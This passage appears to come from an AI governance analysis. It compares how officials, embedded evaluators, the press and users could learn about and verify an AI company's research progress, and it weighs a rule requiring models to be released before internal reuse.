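| They can check it | Rarely | The evaluators can, but readers mostly cannot | No | Yes, by using the model |
| They can recognise the larger danger | If officials have the expertise | Yes, if the evaluators explain it well | No | For familiar failures, but hardly for research ability |
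| They know that others have seen it | No | Yes, if the press covers the report | No | Yes |

Requiring release before reuse is the best option for checking and shared knowledge. But users cannot measure how fast a company's research is moving or tell whether the company has obeyed the rule. Embedded evaluators can examine both, so a release rule would still need them. Officials could also learn about both if the law let them inspect a company's records as well as receive its summaries, but they would not have to tell anyone else.
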